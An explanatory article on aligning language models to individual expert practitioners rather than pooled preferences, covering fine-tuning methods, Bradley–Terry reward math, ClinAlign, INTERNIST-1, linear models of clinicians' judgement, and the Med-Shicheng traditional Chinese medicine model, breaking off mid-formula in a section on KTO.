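# Aligning language models to the judgement of individual expert practitioners

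## Training on pooled preferences and training on one practitioner

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Before releasing one, its developers train it further to answer questions usefully, which requires a standard for a good answer. For most models, that standard comes from pooled preferences, which are ratings or choices from many people combined into one training target. In a smaller body of work, developers build practitioner models, which they train or instruct to reproduce the judgement of one particular doctor, judge, medic or evaluator. This ambition is older than language models; in the 1970s, researchers built a diagnostic program on what one physician knew.

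Both kinds of model use the same few training methods. They differ in whose judgements go into the data and in how training handles conflicts between those judgements.

### How developers adapt a pretrained model

Pretraining, the long initial stage of training, produces a base model that mainly continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

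The least invasive way to steer a model is to write instructions into the prompt, which leaves its weights, the numbers set in pretraining, unchanged. The developer often adds a few solved examples, such as five old cases with the physician's decision on each, before the new case. This is called few-shot prompting, and it costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) identifies two limits. Prompts have limited space, so a long history must be summarised, which loses detail. Prompts also change a model's surface behaviour more easily than the way it reasons. Both limits would matter for a practitioner with thirty years of cases, though this is a position paper and doesn't test the second.

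Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. It is further training on example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give, such as case histories paired with a physician's own written assessments. The model reads the case and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the assessment that the physician actually wrote. Training then shifts the weights so that those tokens become more probable. As Lambert explains, the objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards it. Training lowers this quantity:

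loss = −Σ log P(token t of the answer | the case and the earlier tokens of the answer)

The loss weights every token equally. In a 200-word assessment, the name of the drug may take up two or three tokens, while the physician's habits of phrasing fill much of the rest. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning the physician's writing style before it has learned much about their clinical decisions.

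Updating every weight of a large model for every practitioner would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the expense. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the correction. Engineers call the pair of thin matrices an adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, less than one per cent as many (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used LoRA to fit Meta's LLaMA to clinical notes.

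LoRA is useful for anyone who wants several practitioner models, because one server can hold many adapters in memory over a single shared base model, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from an AI company, points out. A hospital could in principle keep one model and a separate adapter for each consultant. The experiments also found that LoRA generally learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and one person's case files are a small dataset by that standard. LoRA fell behind in some runs that processed large batches of examples at each training step, and when the data outgrew the adapter's capacity. LoRA determines only where the model stores what it learns, and developers combine it with either supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

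Preference training uses comparisons between outputs to make preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective by training the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

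### The Bradley–Terry formula and a 60/40 split

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The score of answer a is r(a), and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the differences stay the same.

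Suppose 100 physicians read the same case. Sixty prefer treatment plan A and forty prefer plan B, each with sound reasons. Training fits the scores that make these choices most probable, which means setting σ(r(A) − r(B)) to 0.6. The gap r(A) − r(B) is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap describes the group accurately, since the 60/40 split can be recovered from it.

The split can disappear at the next step, when developers optimise the language model against the scores. In the ideal result of that step, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where β sets how strongly the optimisation favours higher scores (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A model that starts out equally likely to recommend either plan will recommend A 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at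 10, all from the same hundred opinions. A system that always gives its most probable answer will recommend A to every patient at any of these settings.

The pooled model therefore loses the judgement of the forty physicians, although none of them erred. Even at the mildest setting, it would recommend B at random in four conversations out of ten, with no connection to the reasons that led anyone to choose it. The formula represents neither those reasons nor the people who held them, because r(A) carries no label for the physician. If each physician had a separate score, the gap would be positive for sixty of them and negative for forty. A practitioner model fitted to one of the forty would recommend B, using the same formula and the same case.

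Halpern and colleagues note that prominent systems reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote before training, which makes a 60/40 split look identical to a 95/5 split. They also explain that, with more than two options and under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the example also had a plan C, and 45 physicians ranked the plans A, C, B, another 40 ranked them B, C, A, and 15 ranked them C, A, B. Sixty would still prefer A to B, but C would beat A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40. C would therefore get the highest score, and the optimised model would recommend a plan that only 15 physicians in 100 put first. Choosing a broadly acceptable answer suits a question of tone, but it is harder to defend for a treatment when the physicians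 had good grounds for their first choices.

DPO has all of the same problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO makes the reward model implicit but adds no theory of whose preferences count.

The usual defence of pooling is that disagreement is mostly noise. Annotators get tired, misread the question or reward a confident tone, and when many experts err in different directions, their errors partly cancel. Where there is one right answer and people miss it at random, the majority is a good guide. Halpern and colleagues object that standard reward learning treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth, even on questions where no common truth exists. The arithmetic is the same in both situations, so we cannot tell from the resulting gap of 0.41 whether the annotators made random errors or really disagreed.

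### Pooled expert preferences in ClinAlign

Recruiting experts as annotators improves the labels, but their judgements are still pooled. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities, is a current example from medicine. The team started with 103,575 user questions, each with answers from two different models and the user's choice between them, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 medical ones. Three physicians then compared each pair of answers afresh. Their choices matched the original users' only 60 to 64% of the time, which is a strong argument for asking physicians.

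The physicians also disagreed with one another. All three made the same choice on 55.2% of the questions, and they split two to one on the rest. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Lyu and colleagues used the majority vote as the clinicians' preference, so on roughly 3,150 questions the label differs from one physician's choice. Some of those minority votes were surely mistakes, but others may have been carefully considered disagreements, and majority voting doesn't distinguish between the two.

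The later stages also relied on consensus. GPT-5.1 drafted a checklist for each question to explain the majority's choice, one physician revised it, and a second had to agree before the team accepted it. This took 1.34 rounds on average. The team then grouped recurring checklist items into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and revised them with physicians until they agreed. Under one principle, the model should convey potential seriousness in calm language and give the next steps in order. Few physicians would disagree with that. Because a principle needed broad agreement to be included, a cardiologist's unusual threshold for ordering a scan would have had little chance of becoming one.

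The method is cheap and works well by its own measure. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on it, at a cost of about $15,000. Reinforcement learning against their checklists raised a small open model, Qwen3-4B, from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard portion of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. A larger Qwen model went from 15.0% to 33.4% after the team used the principles to write checklists for 16,872 further questions. But HealthBench also marks answers against written criteria, so the scores show how well the models meet an explicit common standard and give little evidence of how the outvoted physicians would have rated the answers.

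A pilot experiment in the same paper is directly relevant to practitioner models, many of which rely on supervised fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions and held out 2,000 others for testing. The score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, while the held-out score fluctuated without lasting improvement. GPT-5.1 wrote the training answers with access to clinicians' ideal replies, so the pilot did not test imitation of a real physician. It does show that fine-tuning can steadily improve a model's performance on its training cases with almost no benefit on new ones.

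### Decisions, grounds and manner

A physician treats an elderly patient with pneumonia at home because her breathing is stable, her daughter lives with her, and she became delirious during her last hospital stay. The physician's note opens with the family situation, uses short sentences and ends with a review date. A practitioner model could copy the decision to treat at home, the grounds for it, or the manner of the note, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A model that used only age and oxygen level might reach the same decision in every such case while ignoring the daughter and the delirium. Another might send the patient to hospital but write a note that colleagues would take for the physician's own.

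Fidelity, the closeness of a practitioner model to its practitioner, should therefore be specified as fidelity in decisions, in grounds or in manner. Grounds are the hardest of these to observe. The best evidence for them is usually case reasoning, the recorded path from the facts of a case to a decision. In a medical file, that path might run from findings through diagnosis and treatment principle to prescription. Even a full record may mislead, because what experts say about their work can differ from what they do. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this difference in people who score business proposals.

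The distinction also matters to people who use such systems. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 members of the public a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or stay at home to prepare for work. Three chatbots answered each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared. The second recommended the same decision for other reasons, and the third argued from the person's values to the opposite decision. Asked whom they would consult, participants chose the third chatbot most often, in 40% of selections, about ten percentage points more than the second. In choosing an adviser, then, they gave more weight to shared reasons than to a shared decision. The study is only suggestive about how a surgeon would regard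 a model of a colleague, because it tested lay people on everyday dilemmas and inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it.

Professional judgement also differs from personal taste, the subject of most research on personalised models. Gârbacea's examples are users who want formal or casual language, concise definitions or long explanations, mathematical notation or analogies. Gârbacea also uses a 60/40 split, in which the larger group of annotators prefers direct answers and the smaller one prefers nuanced caveats. Readers are the final judges of what helps them, and someone who likes analogies cannot be mistaken about liking them. But a physician who decides that a patient can safely stay at home is making a claim about another person's health, which may turn out to be wrong within a week.

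Methods for training a model on a user's taste need little change to train it on a practitioner's judgement, because an adapter can store either. But success has to be tested differently. A user's satisfaction is good evidence that a model has learned their taste, while a practitioner's approval of a model trained on their judgement shows only that the two agree. The files that record practitioners' judgement also record their tastes, such as a preference for short notes or a certain drug brand.

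### Why people want practitioner models

One motive is that expertise is scarce. An experienced practitioner can be in only one place at a time and eventually retires. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, hopes that other practitioners guided by an experienced medic's principles could triage and treat larger groups more quickly. The same hope motivated Med-Shicheng, a small language model built to reproduce the judgement of five master physicians.

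Another reason to match a single practitioner is that some cases have no agreed answer. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had such cases in mind when it began In the Moment, a programme on triage software set to match a particular medic. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes two seasoned commanders who face the same situation and choose different tactics. Conventional evaluation scores a system against an agreed right outcome, which these cases lack. If 60% of physicians favour one answer, asking a thousand instead of a hundred would measure that share more precisely, but the other 40% would still disagree. Matching a named person at least gives developers a definite target.

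Finally, people may be more willing to delegate a decision to a system that decides as they would. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an In the Moment study of 64 military medical personnel by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that participants preferred the aligned system to an unaligned one in 85% of choices, but they had to choose one of the two. In Park and colleagues' study, members of the public could reject every chatbot offered. They did so 12% of the time when choosing one to consult and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. People may therefore prefer a system that decides as they would and still not want any system to act for them.

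One worry is overfitting, in which a model learns features of the training cases, or of the person it imitates, that do not help with new cases. Another is homogenisation, the loss of variety among decisions when many of them come from one source.

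## Early models of a single expert: INTERNIST-1 and the statistical study of clinicians

Long before language models, researchers had two ways to capture one expert's judgement in a computer. They could ask the expert to explain their reasoning, then write it down as rules and numbers, or they could fit a formula to the expert's past decisions alone. In the 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh took the first approach, questioning its expert at length to build INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Psychologists who studied clinicians mostly preferred the second.

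### Jack Myers and the first program

Jack Myers chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, he had a photographic memory, spent about 20 hours a week in the library and was known as the Sherlock Holmes of American diagnosis. Even so, he had concluded that the field had outgrown any one person's memory. He also turned to computers because, as he writes in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, busy doctors often had the facts needed to reach an unusual diagnosis but never thought of it.

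Myers's partner, the computer scientist Harry Pople, knew no medicine, so Myers worked through dozens of published cases aloud, explaining at every step what a finding meant and why it made him think of a particular disease. Pople analysed these sessions with a technique that Herbert Simon had developed to study how chess masters solve problems. Myers compared the experience to psychoanalysis, and others jokingly called the project "Jack in the box".

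The first program failed. To make his reasoning clear to a layman, Myers had explained a lot of anatomy and physiology, and Pople had built it all into the program. It searched long chains of causes, took exponentially longer as the number of findings grew, and got stuck in loops. Myers thought that diagnosticians seldom use such knowledge consciously; they know where the liver is without thinking about it. His explanations were accurate but included much that he didn't use when diagnosing. In 1972 Myers and Pople started again with a much simpler design.

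### Disease profiles and scores

By 1982 INTERNIST-1 held more than 500 disease profiles, which drew on about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) estimated in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that the work had taken 15 person-years. Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease and gives each finding two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding.

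In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do patients with many other diseases. Mallory bodies, clumps of protein that a liver biopsy can show, score 3 on both. Alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause, and roughly half of patients with the disease have them. Each finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which is the same in every profile and measures how important it is to explain the finding.

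INTERNIST-1 converted these numbers into points and scored every disease that could account for any of the patient's findings:

score = findings explained + bonus − expected findings that are absent − findings left unexplained

INTERNIST-1 added points to a disease's score for each finding the disease explained: 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points for evoking strengths from 0 to 5. It subtracted 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points for each expected finding that was absent, depending on the finding's frequency, and 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points for each finding the disease did not explain, depending on the finding's import. It also added a bonus if the disease had a known link to one the program had already diagnosed.

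Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism (10 points), spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (10), jaundice (4) and fever (1). These findings add 25 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, but the patient has a good appetite, which subtracts 15. Another finding, with an import of 2, is not in the disease's profile and subtracts 6, leaving a score of 4.

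A disease with a score of 4 could still be accepted, because only the gap between the scores of competing diseases mattered. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone; otherwise the patient might have both. The program accepted the leading diagnosis if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that indicates only one disease. If the lead was too small, the program asked all the useful questions about history and physical examination before asking for laboratory tests. After accepting a diagnosis, which it could not later withdraw, the program set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process with the rest.

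The program drew more on Myers's method than on the facts he knew. He insisted on published evidence rather than relying on his memory, and a finding entered a profile only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. But the literature rarely gave usable figures, so the team read it and then used their own judgement to set the evoking strengths and frequencies. Miller recalls that Myers also refused to adjust the profiles to improve the program's results on particular test cases. This gave some protection against overfitting.

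### The 1982 evaluation

For the first systematic test, Miller and colleagues used hard cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an expert discussant reasons through the case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The team reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 for which the program had a profile of every major diagnosis. Those 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

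| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 performed nearly as well as the clinicians who had treated the patients, but much worse than the discussants. The selection of cases helped it, because it could diagnose only diseases for which it had a profile, and the team estimated that its profiles covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. The test also provides little evidence of how closely the program matched Myers's judgement, because it compared the program with the pathologists' findings and not with what Myers would have decided.

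The most common fault, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver disease. The profile for encephalopathy listed low potassium alongside the disorder's effects, so in one case the program treated the low potassium as explained by the encephalopathy and never looked for its cause. The program's makers knew the difference between causes and effects, but the profiles had no way to record it. The program also double-counted related findings. Patients with high blood levels of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, usually have it in their urine too, but the program awarded points for each finding as if the two were independent.

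### QMR and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the mid-1980s the project split. Pople wanted CADUCEUS, a program that could reason about the timing, location and severity of an illness, which would have required far more detailed profiles. Myers replied that he had already spent a person-decade on the profiles and did not have another person-century left. He and Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, kept the existing profiles and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR) around them.

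QMR ran on microcomputers, and doctors could browse it like a textbook as well as submit a case for diagnosis. It accepted abbreviations such as "PAI ABD RUQ", whereas INTERNIST-1 users had to type "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT" exactly. Both programs had trouble with the course of a disease over time. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* later compared QMR with three other programs on 105 difficult cases and found that none was best on every measure.

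The profiles took a lot of work to make and maintain. According to Miller, a contributor needed two to four weeks of full-time work for a single disease and read between 50 and 250 journal articles. The total over the decades was about 50 person-years. Known findings for a typical disease changed by 1 to 3% a year, and if a profile left out a genuine finding, the program counted that finding against the disease. Getting an expert's knowledge into a form that the program could use took years, much longer than writing the program itself, and researchers in artificial intelligence came to call this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

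At Pittsburgh, much of that work depended on Myers. He dictated entries at the terminal, and his reputation attracted the students and doctors who volunteered to draft profiles. Miller eventually took over supervising them. The rule about published evidence probably made this handover easier, since a successor could check an entry against the literature without asking Myers what he had meant. Myers, whose judgement the program was supposed to copy, wrote that the project had influenced his own diagnostic habits.

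### A formula fitted to one judge's decisions

Fitting a formula to an expert's judgements avoids the interviews. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed using linear models to study how corn judges made their decisions. The researcher collects one judge's ratings of many cases, each described by the same set of numbers, or cues. Linear regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce the ratings, and the weighted sum of the cues is the model of the judge. Fitting it doesn't require knowing which ratings were right.

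To compare the model with the judge, psychologists use the lens model of Egon Brunswik, in which a person views something hidden, such as a disease, through the cues. Researchers fit one formula to the judge's ratings and another, from the same cues, to the true outcomes. The lens model equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, present it, connects the two:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

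Every symbol except the square roots is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the ratings and the formula fitted to them.
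- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a revealing combination of cues.

The model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly. Its R_s is therefore 1, the second term vanishes, and its achievement is G · R_e. Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the benefit of replacing the judge with the model:

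gain = G · R_e · (1 − R_s) − C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

When G is positive, the model gains from perfect consistency but loses whatever the judge knew that the formula could not express. Which effect is larger depends on the task and the judge.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with statistical models of their judgement. Each psychologist had read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yielded 11 scores per patient, and had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the patients' hospital diagnoses only to measure accuracy. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to.

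The models were only slightly more accurate than the clinicians. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. With those values, a model gains about 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses about 0.05 from lacking the clinician's insight, for a net gain of about 0.03. The clinicians did see something in the profiles that the formulas did not capture, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this insight increased it.

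Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired, ill or distracted, so they rate the same profile differently on different days. The formula keeps the policy that runs through all the ratings and drops these lapses, so it can outperform the clinician without any new information about patients. However, R_s falls below 1 whenever the ratings depart from a weighted sum, including when a judge combines cues in a complicated but perfectly consistent way. Only a measure of retest agreement can separate lapses from a policy too complex for the formula to represent.

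A formula with 11 weights might also succeed by overfitting, so Goldberg repeated the comparison on held-out cases. Models fitted to only a tenth of the profiles still beat the clinicians they modelled in 72% of comparisons on the rest. This is encouraging for anyone with a modest number of case files, but these files were unusually tidy because each contained the same 11 numbers.

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings predicted the diagnoses better than the typical model of an individual clinician, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average brought no further improvement, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings. The usual argument for pooling predicts this for tasks with a right answer.

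### Dawes and the random weights

Dawes calls replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping". (The term is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name, and many researchers now say "judgemental bootstrapping".) Dawes asked whether these models succeed because they capture the judge's expertise, or whether almost any weighted sum would do. To find out, he and Bernard Corrigan built formulas whose weights were random except for their signs, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table gives each method's correlation with the true outcomes in five studies.

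| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from the MMPI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses under a set rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

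The models of judges were more accurate than the judges every time, but they were no more accurate overall than models with random weights and always less accurate than models with equal weights. The weights that made each judge distinctive had added little or nothing to accuracy. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but much worse at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, for example, doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on features the same doctors had recorded did.

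The result makes it harder to show that a model has captured one person's reasons, because formulas with quite different weights often produce similar answers. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. The psychologist Paul Hoffman had already warned that these formulas simulate a judge's decisions without describing the thought behind them.

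Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers were right 74% of the time against 72% for their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers. Whether the officers or the models did better depended on how the researcher had prepared the cues, so small differences in either direction call for caution.

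### How large the advantage is for experts

Later reviews support the general finding. Karelaia and Hogarth combined 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. The models' figure may be somewhat high, because they calculated it from the lens model equation and did not test the models on held-out cases. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, and when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves. Practitioners usually have to find the cues as well as weigh them.

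*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people making real decisions seldom get it. It covered 1,110 models across 52 tasks, and the models outperformed the judges on 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), and 0.01 for medical experts. On this evidence, a simple model of an experienced doctor will probably perform about as well as the doctor.

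### The mistakes that remain

Bootstrapping removes only the errors that vary from case to case. Suppose a clinician wrongly believes that a high score on one MMPI scale indicates psychosis. Regression will give that scale a large weight, and the model will apply that weight to every patient, including those for whom the clinician would have forgotten to consider the scale. In the lens model equation, a mistaken policy has a low G, which perfect consistency doesn't change. If the policy as a whole is wrong enough to make G negative, greater consistency makes the predictions worse. Goldberg quotes an earlier passage in which Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser observed that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

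The least accurate of Goldberg's clinicians had a correlation of 0.14, and the model of that clinician reached 0.16. The best model reached 0.43. Accuracy therefore depended far more on which clinician was modelled than on the modelling itself, and Goldberg found no dependable way to choose a clinician without knowing the true diagnoses. A clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse.

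## Med-Shicheng: five master physicians in one small language model

A language model can learn from case notes and books in their original wording, unlike INTERNIST-1 and the formulas fitted to clinicians' ratings. In March 2026 a team led from Beijing University of Chinese Medicine used this ability to build Med-Shicheng, a single model that imitates five well-known doctors of traditional Chinese medicine. *Shicheng* is the Chinese term for handing down a craft or body of thought from one generation to the next (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *From Physician Expertise to Clinical Agents*). Masters in this tradition train only a few apprentices. The team wanted their methods to reach ordinary clinics, so the model had to be small. It has 1.5 billion weights and can run on a consumer graphics card, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model the team used for comparison, has 671 billion.

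### From symptoms to herbs

A doctor of traditional Chinese medicine looks at the patient, listens, smells, asks questions and feels the pulse. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the doctor then matches the findings to a pattern, or syndrome, which guides the choice of herbs and doses. One such syndrome is "liver depression and spleen deficiency", a term from the tradition's own theory of the body, not a disease in the modern medical sense. A prescription often combines about a dozen herbs, so two doctors who agree on the syndrome can still prescribe quite differently.

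Med-Shicheng performs seven tasks in one long answer. It analyses the cause and course of the illness, names the syndrome, sets a treatment principle, writes a prescription, explains the prescription, predicts how the symptoms may change and which herbs to change in response, and advises the patient. Because the answer covers the full reasoning about a case, the model could in principle match its doctors' reasons as well as their decisions.

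### The doctors' files

The team had two kinds of material for each doctor: records of real cases, and books and articles about the doctor's methods.

| Doctor | Case records | Tokens of books and articles |
|---|---|---|
| Huaitang Du | 872 | 64,503 |
| Xiaohong Gu | 570 | 58,333 |
| Bowei Qin | 280 | 60,102 |
| Shaoqin Zhao | 160 | 185,252 |
| Fengchun Wang | 140 | 188,833 |
| Total | 2,022 | 557,023 |

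Qin, Zhao and Wang are dead, and Du is over 90. Gu is still active and is a corresponding author of the paper. According to Luo and colleagues, the doctors' students usually summarised and verified the research articles, so some of the material is the students' account of how their teachers thought.

### Five training stages

1. **General medicine of the tradition.** The team took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small Chinese base model, and continued its pretraining on 3.4 billion tokens of textbooks, writings from ten schools of Chinese medicine, and research articles, some of them on the five doctors.
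2. **Ordinary practice.** Supervised fine-tuning on 302,000 examples taught the model to produce a complete treatment plan. The examples included 30,000 clinic records and 2,000 records drawn from audio recordings of consultations.
3. **More flexible reasoning.** The plans from stage two were too rigid. The team used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. It also had the model write ten answers to each question, and kept the answers that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored above 8.5. This produced 96,000 examples.
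4. **The five doctors' methods.** A second round of supervised fine-tuning used about 500,000 examples. Most came from the five doctors' cases, and the team added examination questions and general facts so that the model would not lose its broader knowledge.
5. **The five doctors' preferences.** Preference training used 381,000 outputs, each with a label of good or bad.

The first three stages train the model in Chinese medicine generally, and almost all the training meant to capture individual doctors comes in the last two. A single set of weights covers all five doctors. Luo and colleagues state that the five systems of knowledge do not interfere with each other, but they did not train a separate model on any one doctor to check.

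Some of the reported sizes cannot be right. The 381,000 outputs in stage five reportedly total 9.35 million tokens, or about 25 tokens each, but an answer that covers the seven tasks has more than 1,500.

### How a case record becomes a training example

A case record shows what the doctor found and prescribed, but the team also wanted the model to learn the reasoning in between. The team summarised each doctor's characteristic methods from their publications, then expanded every case into a chain of reasoning in a fixed order: cause, syndrome, treatment principle, prescription, explanation, the doctor's special theory where relevant, later changes to the herbs, and advice. Each chain appears twice in the training example, as a first-person monologue and then as a report under headings.

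The model therefore learns the team's reconstruction of the doctor's reasons. This reconstruction may often be correct, since it draws on the doctors' own publications and the team included people who know the tradition well, but three of the doctors could not check it. Even Jack Myers's explanations of his own cases were an imperfect guide to how he diagnosed, and a chain of reasoning written afterwards by someone else has more room for error.

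The team then attached passages from the doctor's writings to each case. It divided the writings into passages of 512 tokens, adjusted to end with a complete sentence, which would give roughly 114 passages for Gu and 369 for Wang. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, picked the three passages closest in meaning to each case. Each training example showed the case followed by these passages, and the model had to produce the doctor's reasoning and prescription. This should help the model connect a general theory to a particular patient. But the doctor may not have had those passages in mind, since the embedding model selected them only for their similarity to the case.

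### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

For the last stage, Luo and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), though they mistakenly expand the abbreviation as "Knowledge Transfer Optimization". The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method in *KTO*.

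Whereas DPO trains on pairs of outputs, KTO needs only single outputs with a label of good or bad. That suits a doctor's files, which contain what the doctor did and rarely an alternative that the doctor rejected. In its simplest form, with equal weight on good and bad outputs, KTO works as follows:

r = log [P_new(output | case) / P_old(output | case)]

value of a good output = σ(β(r − z))

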